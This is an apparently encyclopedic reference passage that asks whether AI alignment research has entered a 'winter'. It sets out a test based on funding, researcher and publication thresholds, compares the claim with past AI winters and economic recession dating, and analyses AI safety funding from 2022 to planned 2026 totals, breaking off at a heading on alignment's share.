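# Is there an "alignment winter"? How to test the claim that AI alignment research has slowed

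## What is being claimed, and by whom

Alignment research is the study of how to get AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. An "alignment winter" would be a sustained fall in the attention, money or people devoted to this research, or in its results. The term comes from "AI winters", periods when funders lost faith in artificial intelligence and took their money elsewhere. Writers have applied the word "winter" to alignment, or to AI safety more broadly, since at least 2023, sometimes as a forecast and sometimes as a warning. They rarely say how large a fall they mean, and they do not all mean a fall in the same thing.

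### Alignment inside AI safety

Safety researchers often define the alignment problem narrowly, as getting an AI system to do what its user wants. This definition concerns the system's motives, not its ability or morality. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an article from an AI news publication, says that an aligned system may try to carry out a task but be too stupid to succeed, and that a system running a phishing campaign for a scammer is aligned with the scammer. Newspapers tend to use a wider sense. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, requires a system's actions to stay consistent with human goals, values and intentions, a standard the phishing system would presumably fail.

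The problem arises because developers train modern AI systems instead of programming them directly. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. This gives it many abilities but no particular tendency to use them as asked. Users of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, needed some skill to get it to do things it was plainly able to do. Developers therefore add a second stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers, a separate model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the language model further to give answers that the separate model scores highly.

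The method made language models into usable assistants, but it works only as long as people can recognise a good answer. In 2023 Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote that people would not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves, according to Transformer. A good deal of alignment research tries to overcome this limit. Some researchers look for ways for a weaker overseer to check a stronger system (scalable oversight). Others try to read a model's workings from the numbers inside it (interpretability), provoke models into misbehaving under test, or study how what models learn in training carries over to new situations. An older strand, which began before there were capable language models to experiment on, is mostly theory.

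The encyclopedia article *AI safety* describes alignment as one part of AI safety, alongside monitoring AI systems for risks and making them more robust. It also includes norms, policy and advocacy for regulation in the field. Most published figures cover AI safety as a whole. *A layman friendly summary of alignment research*, a forum post, concludes that the resources going to safety set an upper limit on those going to alignment. The resources for alignment can still shrink while the safety budget grows, so that growth does not by itself rule out an alignment winter.

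The line between alignment research and ordinary product development is also unclear. Strauss, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, use "AI alignment" for the training that comes after a model learns to predict text, including reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback. By that definition, any company that trains a chatbot this way does alignment work. Someone who uses the term only for supervising superhuman systems will find much less of it.

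### Who does the work and who pays

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, have alignment teams. OpenAI's Superalignment team has since collapsed, and Leike now leads the Alignment Science team at its rival Anthropic. These companies also lead in capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more, and they publish a good part of the safety literature. Strauss and colleagues classified 1,178 of 9,439 generative AI papers from five companies and six universities, about one in eight, as work on safety and reliability. They add that companies increasingly keep their findings internal, so publications may understate what the labs do.

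Outside the companies, university professors and their students work on alignment, as do nonprofits such as Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was long the main home of theoretical alignment research. Governments became involved later. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of frontier systems dating back to November 2023, in areas relevant to national security and public safety. In 2025 the institute launched a fund for alignment projects at other organizations.

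Philanthropists pay for much of the nonprofit work, and a single donor can matter a great deal. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* summarises New York Times reporting that the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations before it went bankrupt in 2022, and that the recipients might have to return much of it. That total covers much more than alignment work and includes promised money that never arrived.

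Private investors have joined them. Singh cites The Economist's count of 29 independent research laboratories founded over two years, which have raised $23 billion between them. The best known is Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI and which has reportedly raised $8 billion. The company intends to advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them, and nobody outside it can say how much of the $8 billion is for alignment.

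### The two AI winters

By the usual account AI has been through two winters, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993.

The first story starts in Britain, where the Science Research Council wanted grounds for withdrawing funds from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the country's most important centre for AI. It commissioned a report from the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill. In his 1973 report, Lighthill supported practical work on automation and studies of the brain, but opposed funding attempts to combine the two into a science of machine intelligence. The same year, the US Congress barred ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, from funding work without a direct military purpose. ARPA had been the main funder of AI research at MIT and Stanford, and by one report had spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined.

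The historian Thomas Haigh doubts that this amounted to a winter. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), he accepts that a few famous laboratories may have suffered but finds no broader decline. SIGART, the AI interest group of the computer scientists' society ACM, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by the middle of 1978, while ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Membership is a weak measure, since it costs little and brings no research money. Still, Haigh's explanation for the belief in a winter is persuasive. The people at the hardest-hit laboratories also gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. The closure of a celebrated alignment team could similarly be mistaken for a decline across the field.

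There is little dispute about the second winter. It centred on expert systems, programs that apply rules engineers have drawn from interviews with specialists. Start-ups multiplied, and in 1983 DARPA (formerly ARPA) began a Strategic Computing Initiative, with a self-driving military vehicle as one of its test cases. Speech recognition went well, but much of the rest disappointed. At the end of 1987 the agency abandoned the vehicle, and its leaders redirected computer research towards high-performance numerical computing. The commercial market failed because, as Haigh describes in Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, companies that had bought software to replace experts had to hire new experts to maintain it. The computer maker DEC, whose expert systems were the showpiece of the industry, had 59 technical staff maintaining them by 1989. Haigh says this winter lasted two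 decades instead of six years, though he notes that AI funding and publications in South Korea rose during the late 1980s and early 1990s.

The term "AI winter" was in use before the downturn it now describes. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American AI association, held during the boom, on the unease of longer-serving researchers who thought expectations were too high. Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which the military programme collapsed, the start-ups failed, money for anything connected with AI disappeared, and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. He said some people called this the "AI winter", by analogy with nuclear winter.

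Something like the renaming did occur. Work on neural networks, the technique behind today's systems, continued under labels such as machine learning and pattern recognition, largely because "AI" had come to mean rule-based programs. Anyone who measured the field by the phrase "artificial intelligence" would have missed this work. Measuring alignment research by its labels could lead to a similar mistake. The UK's AI Safety Institute, for example, is now called the AI Security Institute.

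### How the word reached alignment

In a 2023 debate over whether governments should halt the training of more powerful models, one opponent predicted that a pause would send alignment research into another winter, because researchers would not have more capable systems to learn from. The opponent saw the years before GPT-3, when the field had little but theory to work on, as an earlier winter.

Writers used the word "winter" again in 2025, this time blaming politics. The AI Action Summit in Paris that February was the third in a series of international meetings that began with safety as their subject, but it gave safety far less attention. In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet wrote of "winter winds" at the summit. They were worried about both research and governance, so the winter they described is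 broader than one in alignment. They also thought it was avoidable, and pointed to technical progress shown at the side events and to Britain's continued investment in its AI institute. Malcolm Murray asked after the summit whether AI safety was finished. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, described the meeting as coordination against safety.

A 2026 post on an online forum described a scenario in which safety work slows just as AI approaches a tipping point, partly because the labs' own product work absorbs researchers. This winter would come from inside the field, without a pause or a hostile government, and could arrive even while every safety team is hiring.

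"Alignment winter" is not an established label and has no agreed definition. These writers had different dangers in mind, and the phrase may well have been used before the 2023 example.

### Several claims under one phrase

The complaint about lost attention is mostly about governments. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, observed that the G7's 2025 statement on AI and prosperity does not contain the word "safety". Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, wrote more cautiously that policymakers' interest had "waxed and waned dramatically". That description has held up better, since by October 2026 Zvi was reporting hearings and a rush of worried members of Congress in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. The wording of a communiqué is also weak evidence about research, because a laboratory can continue its work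 for years without government attention.

A shortage of money is different from a loss of interest and can happen without one, as the bankruptcy of FTX showed. *What happens if we have another AI winter* raises the possibility that a crash in AI shares could cut safety funding just when the public had also stopped worrying, because the wealth of many AI safety donors rises and falls with those shares.

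The usual complaint about staffing is that too few people work on alignment. The forum post *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* makes this complaint about artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most intellectual work, and another post is titled *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment*. A reply to the second post put the number of people in "direct alignment work" at a few hundred. That may be absurdly small for the task, but only a drop in the number would count as a winter. Transformer gives an estimate of about 100 full-time researchers on catastrophic AI risks in 2018, when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, and about six times as many by 2025.

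Some people have left alignment research, one of them for an unexpected reason. Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer, for *No, alignment isn't solved*, that he had quit his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thought current strategies would be enough. One resignation doesn't show whether the total number of researchers has fallen, but it points to a kind of winter that AI never had, in which people leave because they believe the problem is nearly solved.

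The claim about results is the hardest to pin down because people disagree over which results count, and a researcher's view is bound to be influenced by their own part of the field. *The Field of AI Alignment*, a self-described postmortem from December 2024, argues that most safety researchers work on easy problems and neglect the ones on which humanity's survival may depend. A critic with this view would still see stagnation even if new papers appeared every week. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which assembles 323 events across 18 research directions from 2005 to June 2026, finds that new directions have opened while several have gone quiet. Someone who has spent ten years in one of the quiet directions may feel that there is a winter, regardless of how much the field produces overall.

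A claim that alignment has slowed can also refer to its share of AI research, which can fall even as alignment research grows. Safety remains a small fraction of AI research. If alignment went from 100 researchers to 200 while AI research as a whole went from 10,000 to 40,000, the number of alignment researchers would double but their share would halve, from 1% to 0.5%. Someone who thinks alignment must keep pace with capabilities would call that a decline.

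Other critics think AI safety is too dominant. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro argue that it has used political and financial influence to become the main way of assessing AI, and has pushed aside research on harms that people suffer now, especially racial discrimination. Across 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences, safety rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics. Language models sorted the papers by title and abstract, and the safety category includes misuse and security as well as alignment, so these figures don't show whether alignment research itself grew. They do count against the claim that safety research in general has declined. These critics compare safety with ethics, while critics who think safety is neglected compare it with the effort that goes into making models more capable.

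## How to turn the claim into a test

In 2023 William Eden argued in a Twitter thread that AI was in a bubble and that another AI winter was coming. In *The Prospect of an AI Winter* (2023), Erich Grunewald defined a winter as a fall of at least 50% in yearly global AI investment, and put the chance of one by 2030 at 5%. People who warn of an alignment winter have rarely made a claim this easy to check.

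Grunewald also argued that a loss of excitement is not enough, because a winter must always bring a loss of funding. His example was self-driving cars. They had clearly failed to meet expectations and the public had lost interest, but investment in the companies building them exceeded $12 billion in 2021, above the yearly average for the previous decade. He saw no winter there, though he admitted that he had not found very good data. The argument also applies to research, which needs money for staff, computing power, equipment and offices, as *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* points out. A field that has dropped out of the news can carry on for years if its funding continues.

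Two parts of this definition carry over to alignment: the requirement that funding falls, and the practice of naming a threshold in advance. Global AI investment is the wrong measure for alignment, though. It comes from so many investors seeking a return that no single one can halve the total, whereas alignment research has so few funders that one donor's withdrawal can sharply reduce a year's total. An AI winter and an alignment winter could also happen separately. Investors could abandon AI while philanthropists kept funding alignment, or alignment could lose its funding during an AI boom. But the two might coincide. *What happens if we have another AI winter* suggests that people who had urged caution about AI would look like alarmists who had fallen for a bubble, which would probably make it harder for them to raise money.

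### What to count

Suppose that 400 people work on alignment and 200 on the rest of AI safety, and that five years later the numbers are 200 and 600. AI safety as a whole has grown by a third, while alignment has halved. The total could also shrink while alignment stays the same size, for example if governments cut their work on misuse and security.

Even a count of alignment research alone depends on the definition used. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says alignment research aims to make AI do what people intend, keep it from causing harm, and ensure that people can still oversee and control it. The last aim would include work on monitoring untrusted models. A stricter definition might exclude that work, because monitoring doesn't change what a model is trying to do. A funder that switched from the stricter definition to the broader one would report growth even if it funded the same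 projects as before.

The choice of data series can also reverse the conclusion. The supposed AI winter of the 1970s shows up in funding for a few famous laboratories but not in the membership of the field's main society. In Communications of the ACM, Thomas Haigh also examined how often the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared in a large collection of English texts. Its use grew steadily through the 1970s but had stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, which people usually remember as a golden age. Anyone who relied on this series alone would therefore date the winter to the 1960s instead of the 1970s.

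Some measures would not show even the AI winter of the late 1980s. Haigh reported in Communications of the ACM that by 2010 writers were mentioning AI less than a third as often as they had at the peak. Attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after 1986 and reached its lowest point around 1999. But in *Between the Booms*, Haigh says he has seen no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left the subject in large numbers, so a census of AI professors would probably have shown a healthy field.

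Economists have the same difficulty with recessions, so they look at several data series together. In the United States, a committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) decides when a recession began and ended. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* lists personal income, two measures of employment, consumer spending, business sales and industrial production among the figures the committee consults. A recession has to be deep, widespread and lasting, although an extreme result on one criterion can make up for a weaker one on another. The committee has no fixed rule for weighing the figures, which works for a standing body of experts whose decisions people accept. Alignment has no such body, so a fixed rule is safer.

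### Amount or share

An absolute decline is a fall in the amount itself, such as dollars or researchers per year. A relative decline is a fall in alignment's share of a larger total. If alignment grows at a yearly rate *g* and the total at a rate *h*, the share is multiplied each year by (1 + *g*) / (1 + *h*), so it shrinks whenever *h* is larger than *g*.

The two measures can give very different results. If money for alignment grows by 30% a year and spending on AI as a whole by 60%, then after four years alignment has almost three times as much money (1.3⁴ ≈ 2.86) but less than half its former share (0.8125⁴ ≈ 0.44). Someone who defined a winter as a 50% fall in share would declare one despite this growth. In a general AI crash, they would make the opposite error. If alignment lost half its money while AI as a whole lost three-quarters, alignment's share would double.

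Whether to measure alignment research by its absolute amount or by its size relative to the rest of AI depends on what the research is for. If each new generation of AI systems brings new alignment problems, and companies release new generations faster every year, a field that grows slowly is falling behind. If alignment is closer to a fixed set of scientific questions, the amount of work matters and the size of the rest of AI does not. Neither view is obviously wrong. But "winter" has always meant that money and people left a field, and using the word for a field that is growing too slowly would hide the difference between the two situations.

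A share also needs a denominator, and the choice can change the result. AI spending includes the enormous sums spent on data centres, which can grow without a matching increase in papers. Alignment could therefore keep its share of AI papers while its share of AI spending fell sharply.

### Baseline, depth and duration

Suppose funders pay out $40 million, $60 million, $130 million, $60 million and $65 million for alignment in five successive years, with the third figure raised by one very large gift. Funding in the fourth year is 54% lower than in the third, the same as in the second, and 50% higher than in the first. Measuring from the peak, as NBER does for recessions, is the natural choice for a decline, and it stops people from picking whichever earlier year suits their argument. But it also makes the result sensitive to a single unusual year. If the winter disappears when one donor's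 gift is excluded, it is more accurate to say that the field lost a donor.

Grunewald collected some declines that were almost deep enough to count as winters. Corporate investment in AI fell by 49% from 2014 to 2015, and private investment in cryptocurrency companies fell by 48% from 2018 to 2019. A threshold of 45% would make 2015 an AI winter, though few people remember it as one, because neural networks were then making the field popular again. Investment in solar energy fell by 24% between 2011 and 2013, so a threshold of 20% would add a solar winter to the list.

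In a comment on his post, Grunewald called his 50% definition "pretty inclusive (maybe too much so)", because he could imagine investment halving in situations that did not look like a winter. In his example of Britain's railway mania, railway shares lost about 60% of their price between 1845 and 1850, but the country still got its railways. A deep fall in one financial measure is therefore weak evidence of a winter unless it lasts or something besides money also falls.

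Duration matters because research funders spend unevenly. A foundation may award three years of grants in one December and very little in the following year. If a field receives $100 million, then $45 million, then $110 million, the middle year counts as a winter under a one-year rule but not under a two-year rule. NBER accepts much shorter episodes, and counted the two-month collapse of early 2020 as a recession because it was so severe and widespread. But its committee has monthly data, while figures on alignment usually come once a year, if at all.

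The test can also measure either the direction of activity or its level. The NBER considers a recession over when activity starts to rise again, however low it is. One recession ended in June 2009, but American payroll employment did not pass its earlier peak until May 2014. By the NBER's standard, an alignment field that fell from 500 researchers to 150 and then grew to 170 would be in an expansion. Its researchers would probably call it a winter, and it would count as one under a test based on level.

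### The test used in this reference

The following test is this reference's own, and the thresholds are a matter of judgement.

An alignment winter is a period in which funding for alignment research, and the number of researchers, publications or both, fall to half their recent peak or less and stay there for two years in a row. The recent peak is the highest yearly figure of the previous five years. Funding and publications can fall in different years, because papers appear later. Where nobody has counted alignment separately, figures for AI safety can be used instead, but they are weaker evidence. A smaller or shorter fall is an absolute decline but not a winter.

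A slowdown is growth that continues at less than half its earlier rate, for example 15% a year after several years at 40%. Economists make a similar distinction. *Time Series Decomposition and Measurement of Business Cycles, Trends and Growth Cycles* separates business cycles, in which the level of activity rises and falls, from growth cycles, in which growth alternates between fast and slow. Identifying growth cycles requires estimating a trend first, which is hard because trends and cycles affect each other, and harder still for a young field with five or six data points. A slowdown is also a mild finding, because a field can meet the definition while adding as many people as ever. A field that starts with 100 researchers and adds 100 every year grows by 100%, then 50%, then 33%, so it meets the definition in its third year.

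Relative decline and shifts within the field are separate verdicts. Relative decline can occur during a winter, a slowdown or rapid growth. In a shift within the field, effort moves from one kind of alignment or safety work to another while the total holds steady or grows.

The test may give money too much weight. If researchers left because they thought alignment was nearly solved, budgets might hold up for a while as employers tried to replace them, and the test would show only an absolute decline in researchers. It would also find nothing wrong if the field kept its money, people and papers but researchers had stopped learning anything, because results have no agreed yearly count and must be judged separately. Despite these gaps, requiring money to fall still seems right, because counts of people and papers are easier to distort by relabelling, and a fall in either alone could have many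 innocent causes.

The two-year rule also makes the test slow. In October 2026 the latest two complete years are 2024 and 2025, so a collapse that began in 2026 could not yet qualify. NBER has a similar but shorter delay, having announced turning points 4 to 21 months after they happened.

### Which signs come first

Grant decisions and job openings are leading indicators because they change soon after funders and employers change their minds. A foundation that loses interest stops making new grants while its old grantees are still spending, and a company that wants a smaller team usually stops advertising jobs before it dismisses anyone. Headcount tends to change next, followed by publications.

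Two studies of ordinary research grants give an idea of the delay between funding and papers. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that US federal grants that began in 2011, 2015 and 2020 typically yielded the most papers two to four years after they started. Among the 2011 grants, whose papers could be counted over fourteen years, only about half of those from the National Science Foundation and a third of those from the National Institutes of Health had produced at least half of their papers within the first two years. *The Impact of Research Funding on Knowledge Creation and Dissemination* (2020), which covers Swiss grants, finds about one additional article in each of the three years after the year of funding. Researchers starting a new project have to train people and set up equipment before the research can begin.

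Conferences also add a delay. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, set 6 May 2026 as the deadline for submitting papers and 24 September as the date for announcing which ones it had accepted. The meetings take place in December. A paper presented there describes work that was finished seven months earlier and may have begun a year before that.

Suppose funders halved their new alignment grants at the start of 2025. If alignment grants behaved like US federal ones, those awarded in 2023 would produce the most papers from 2025 to 2027, and those awarded in 2024 a year later. The number of papers could therefore keep rising throughout 2026 despite the cut. In alignment, the lag between a cut and a drop in papers is probably shorter, because much of the work needs no laboratory and researchers often post it online within months. The lag can be shorter still inside a company,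 where managers can move a team to other work at once.

Leading signs can warn of a winter, but they cannot prove that there is one. Job openings also drop when employers have filled their vacancies. Funding can be announced well before the research happens. UK AISI's Alignment Project, for example, launched in July 2025 and named its first 60 grant recipients only later. Dating the money by the launch, the awards or the payments could put it in different years. Funding also doesn't always change before research does. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that money and research attention rarely coincide and that one tends to follow the other by years.

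### A fall that nobody can see

Nobody keeps a register of alignment researchers, so people who count them have to decide who qualifies, guess the size of company teams and convert part-time work into full-time equivalents. Their totals could easily be off by 25%.

Take an invented case in which the true number falls from 500 to 400, a drop of 20%, and in which each count has a margin of error of 25%. The first count then stands for anything from 375 to 625 people, and the second for anything from 300 to 500. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Comparing American Community Survey (ACS) Estimates Using Margins of Error* gives a simple way to check whether two such estimates really differ. One divides the difference between them by the square root of the sum of their squared margins of error, and the difference counts as real if the answer is greater than 1. Here the margins are 125 and 100 people:

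|500 − 400| / √(125² + 100²) = 100 / 160 ≈ 0.62

The answer is well below 1, so we cannot tell from the counts that anything has changed, even though one researcher in five has gone. With margins of 10% instead of 25%, the answer would be about 1.56 and the fall would pass the check. With margins of 25%, a fall has to reach about 30% to pass. A halving, from 500 to 250, passes easily at about 1.79. One practical reason to set the threshold as high as half is that smaller falls are hard to tell from noise in counts this rough.

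The formula suits surveys, where errors arise mostly by chance. Errors in counting alignment researchers are more likely to come from the method. If the field shrinks from 500 researchers to 400, a counter who finds three-quarters of them each time will report 375 and then 300, which understates the size of the field but correctly shows a 20% fall. If the counter finds three-quarters of them the first time and all of them the second, the figures will be 375 and 400, and the field will seem to have grown by 7%. Avoiding this error requires using the same definition, sources and method each year.

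### The verdicts, series by series

| Verdict | Money | Researchers | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | At or below half the recent peak for two years. This is always required. | At or below half the recent peak for two years. Required unless publications fall this far. | At or below half the recent peak for two years, probably starting later than the fall in money. Required unless researchers fall this far. |
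| Absolute decline short of a winter | Below the peak, but by less than half or for less than two years. | Below the peak, but by less than half or for less than two years. Rough counts may hide the fall. | Below the peak, but by less than half or for less than two years. Numbers may still be rising if the cuts are recent. |
| Slowdown | Still growing, at less than half the earlier rate. | Still growing, at less than half the earlier rate, even if the number of new people each year is steady. | Still growing, at less than half the earlier rate. |
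| Relative decline | A falling share of all spending on AI, whether or not the amount rises. | A falling share of all AI researchers. | A falling share of all AI papers. |
| Shift within the field | The total holds or grows while grants move from some topics to others. | The total holds or grows while people change topics. | The total holds or grows while papers on some topics become scarce. |

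## Counting the money

Manifund, an online platform for charitable grants, lists thirteen funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Together they gave about $566 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, more than three times as much. The test for an alignment winter requires funding to drop to half its recent peak and stay there for two years. The increase suggests that this hasn't happened, but it doesn't settle the question, because most of the 2026 figures are plans and both years' totals cover much more than alignment. The table also leaves out the years before 2025, when one of the field's largest donors collapsed.

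### The dip after 2022

The best source for those years is *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, for which Stephen McAleese searched the main donors' grant databases for spending on risks from advanced AI. He cites earlier estimates of about $9 million for the whole field in 2017 and about $40 million in 2019, though the 2019 figure covers only donors in the effective altruism movement. His own total for 2024 is $111.2 million. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, supplied $63.6 million of that, mostly from the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main donor is the investor Jaan Tallinn, added $13.2 million. Most of the rest came from the US National Science Foundation and from a one-off OpenAI programme called Superalignment Fast Grants.

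Funding did not rise steadily up to 2024. McAleese's post gives figures for four large funders for each year from 2022 to 2024, though the 2022 amounts for three of them come from an earlier edition.

| Funder | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $73m | $46m | $63.6m |
| FTX Future Fund | $32m | $0 | $0 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $7m | $30m | $13.2m |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $5m | $4.3m | $4m |
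| Sum | $117m | $80.3m | $80.8m |

The total from these four donors was 31% below its 2022 level in both 2023 and 2024, an absolute decline lasting two years but well short of a halving. Most of the drop came from losing one donor, the FTX Future Fund. The other three gave $85 million in 2022, and their total fell by only about 5%.

The Future Fund opened in February 2022 and closed with FTX's bankruptcy that November. McAleese leaves out its grants after August, many of which recipients had to return, and he warns that the fund may never have paid some of those he counts. The collapse also took up other funders' time. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker who started in October 2022 recalls in *New roles on my team* that handling "bailout grants" for FTX's grantees soon became a full-time job, and that more normal work resumed only around the end of January. People had been counting on much more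 than $32 million. One estimate at the time put the loss in expected funding at potentially hundreds of millions of dollars a year, for AI safety and other long-term causes together. Payment data don't include expected grants that were never made, so the table understates how bad the period felt to people who had planned around that money.

The fall in Open Philanthropy's grant total in 2023 is harder to interpret. It often makes large grants that cover several years, such as $11 million over five years to one Berkeley research centre in 2021, and McAleese says this is why its totals fluctuate.

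A narrower count of the same funder's grants looks much worse. Someone who spent a few hours in Open Philanthropy's database found $28 million in grants for technical AI safety in 2024, though the data for that year may have been incomplete. They classed 68% of that money as funding for evaluations and benchmarks. Funding for the rest of technical safety had fallen by about 80% since a peak in 2022, which implies a drop from roughly $45 million to $9 million. This is the closest any of the funding figures come to a winter, and a researcher working on interpretability, for example, could fairly have called it one. But the count covers only one funder and relies on one person's quick classification. Some evaluations also test whether models deceive their overseers, which many people would count as alignment research.

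Also in 2024, Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, withdrew from some of the areas it had funded through Open Philanthropy. A decision like this barely shows in a yearly total, because the money can go to other grantees, and Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending rose that year. But an organisation in one of the abandoned areas could lose its only large donor. By McAleese's figures, Open Philanthropy accounted for 57% of the field's funding in 2024. Moskovitz has since also started giving through other channels. In 2026 he provided $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main round, and he is among the donors to Lightcone Commons, a new pooled fund.

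### Why 2024 and 2025 do not join up

McAleese's $111 million for 2024 and Manifund's $566 million for 2025 don't establish that funding grew fivefold in a year. The figures for the four funders that appear in both sources show why.

| Funder | 2024, McAleese | 2025, Manifund |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | $63.6m | $409m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $13.2m | $35m |
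| Long-Term Future Fund | $4m | $1.2m |
| Manifund | $1.5m | $6m |

Most of the apparent growth comes from Coefficient, whose funding the two sources count differently. McAleese selected individual grants, while Manifund included everything in two of Coefficient's funds: $324 million from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $85 million from a fund for opportunities across global catastrophic risks. The first fund pays for policy work as well as research, and the second is not limited to AI.

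SFF's own chart, which Manifund cites, shows a fall of 15%, from $41 million in 2024 to $35 million in 2025. Joining the sources makes this look like growth of 165%, because it compares the $35 million with McAleese's figure of $13.2 million. McAleese counted only the AI safety grants he could find, out of a total of just under $20 million.

The lists of funders also differ. Manifund's includes Longview Philanthropy (which advises rich donors), the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. These four gave about $115 million in 2025, more than McAleese's total for the entire field a year earlier, and his table lists none of them separately. He left out Longview because it was a smaller funder and much of its money seemed to come from Open Philanthropy. His total does include the National Science Foundation and OpenAI's grants, which Manifund's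 table omits.

Some of the growth is real. A Longview employee said Longview had directed more than twice as much money in 2025 as in 2024, and Manifund's own donations roughly quadrupled. Funding for AI safety very probably rose in 2025, but the size of the increase is unknown. The size matters less here because a winter would have required funding to fall.

### How solid are the plans for 2026?

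Within the bulletin, 2025 and 2026 are at least comparable in principle, because the same people compiled both columns.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
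| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |
| Four smaller funders | $7m | $33m |
| Sum | $566m | $1,852m |

The growth is a little overstated because Astralis, which paid out more than $30 million in its first 18 months, has no entry for 2025. But even if funders paid out only half of what they planned for 2026, the total would be $926 million, 64% more than in 2025. They would have to pay out 69% less than planned for the 2026 total to fall to the 2025 level.

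Funders usually pay out less than they plan to, but the size of the gap varies. It was modest at the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues report that between May 2023 and March 2024 the fund recommended $6.29 million of grants and paid out $5.36 million, or 85%. New foundations can be much slower. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI, had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programmes by late September 2026 but had disbursed nearly $200 million, about a quarter. In June it said that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", its programme on risks from AI, but by November it had not published a list of them. Its $250 million in the table is therefore an estimate based on an announcement. Promised money may also never be paid. The Navigation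 Fund once said that it would give $20 million a year to AI safety, but Manifund believes that this never happened.

Forecasts of individual funders' giving have been too high in some cases and too low in others. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecast that Longview would give $350 million in 2026, which was roughly double the rise in Longview's published total over the first half of the year, from $89 million to $266 million. The November edition lowered the forecast to $200 million, based on hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. SFF's expected figure rose from $30 million to $64 million.

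Coefficient's grants are the largest item and the hardest to check. Its public database is incomplete, because Coefficient adds back-dated grants months later and some very large grants are left out. With the year not yet over, the database listed about $287 million of 2026 grants in the two relevant funds, 30% less than the $409 million for 2025. Manifund names three missing grants: $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Adding them brings the known total for 2026 to about $527 million. That exceeds the 2025 figure, but the two are not directly comparable, because nobody outside Coefficient knows how many grants are missing from 2025.

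The Redwood grant also shows how the same money can be reported as two different amounts. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, put it at $36 million, about half of Manifund's figure. The two figures agree if Stan's covers a single year.

Staff may limit spending more than money does. Coefficient's grantmakers write in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they expect to move around $1 billion in 2026 and need to hire as fast as they can, because finding founders and designing projects takes much more work per dollar than judging applications. They closed one open call for proposals to free staff for that work. Manifund could find three named staff working on AI resilience at the OpenAI Foundation, which comes to $83 million in spending per person if the estimate for 2026 is right. A lack of staff alone will probably delay some of the $1.85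 billion until 2027, and that delay would not mean that funders had lost interest.

Double counting is a smaller problem than it sounds. Coefficient gave the training organisation BlueDot Impact $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes grants too, so some dollars appear in both rows. The Tactical Opportunities Fund also gives partly through Manifund, and the Long-Term Future Fund put around $2 million into Lightcone Commons. It would be far too harsh to treat every dollar from an intermediary as a repeat, but even removing Longview, Astralis, Lightcone Commons, the Tactical Opportunities Fund, BlueDot, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund's successor would cut the total by $408 million and leave $1.44 billion. If only half of that were ever paid, the result would be $722 million, still more than the 2025 total with nothing removed.

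Coefficient's $1 billion may not all be for AI. Manifund describes it as an allocation to catastrophic risks, which would include pandemics, but Coefficient's own grantmakers call it "AI grantmaking". If a third of it went to other risks, the total for 2026 would drop to about $1.5 billion. That would weaken the comparison with 2025 only a little, particularly as the 2025 figure also includes a fund that covers other risks.

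### How much of it is for alignment

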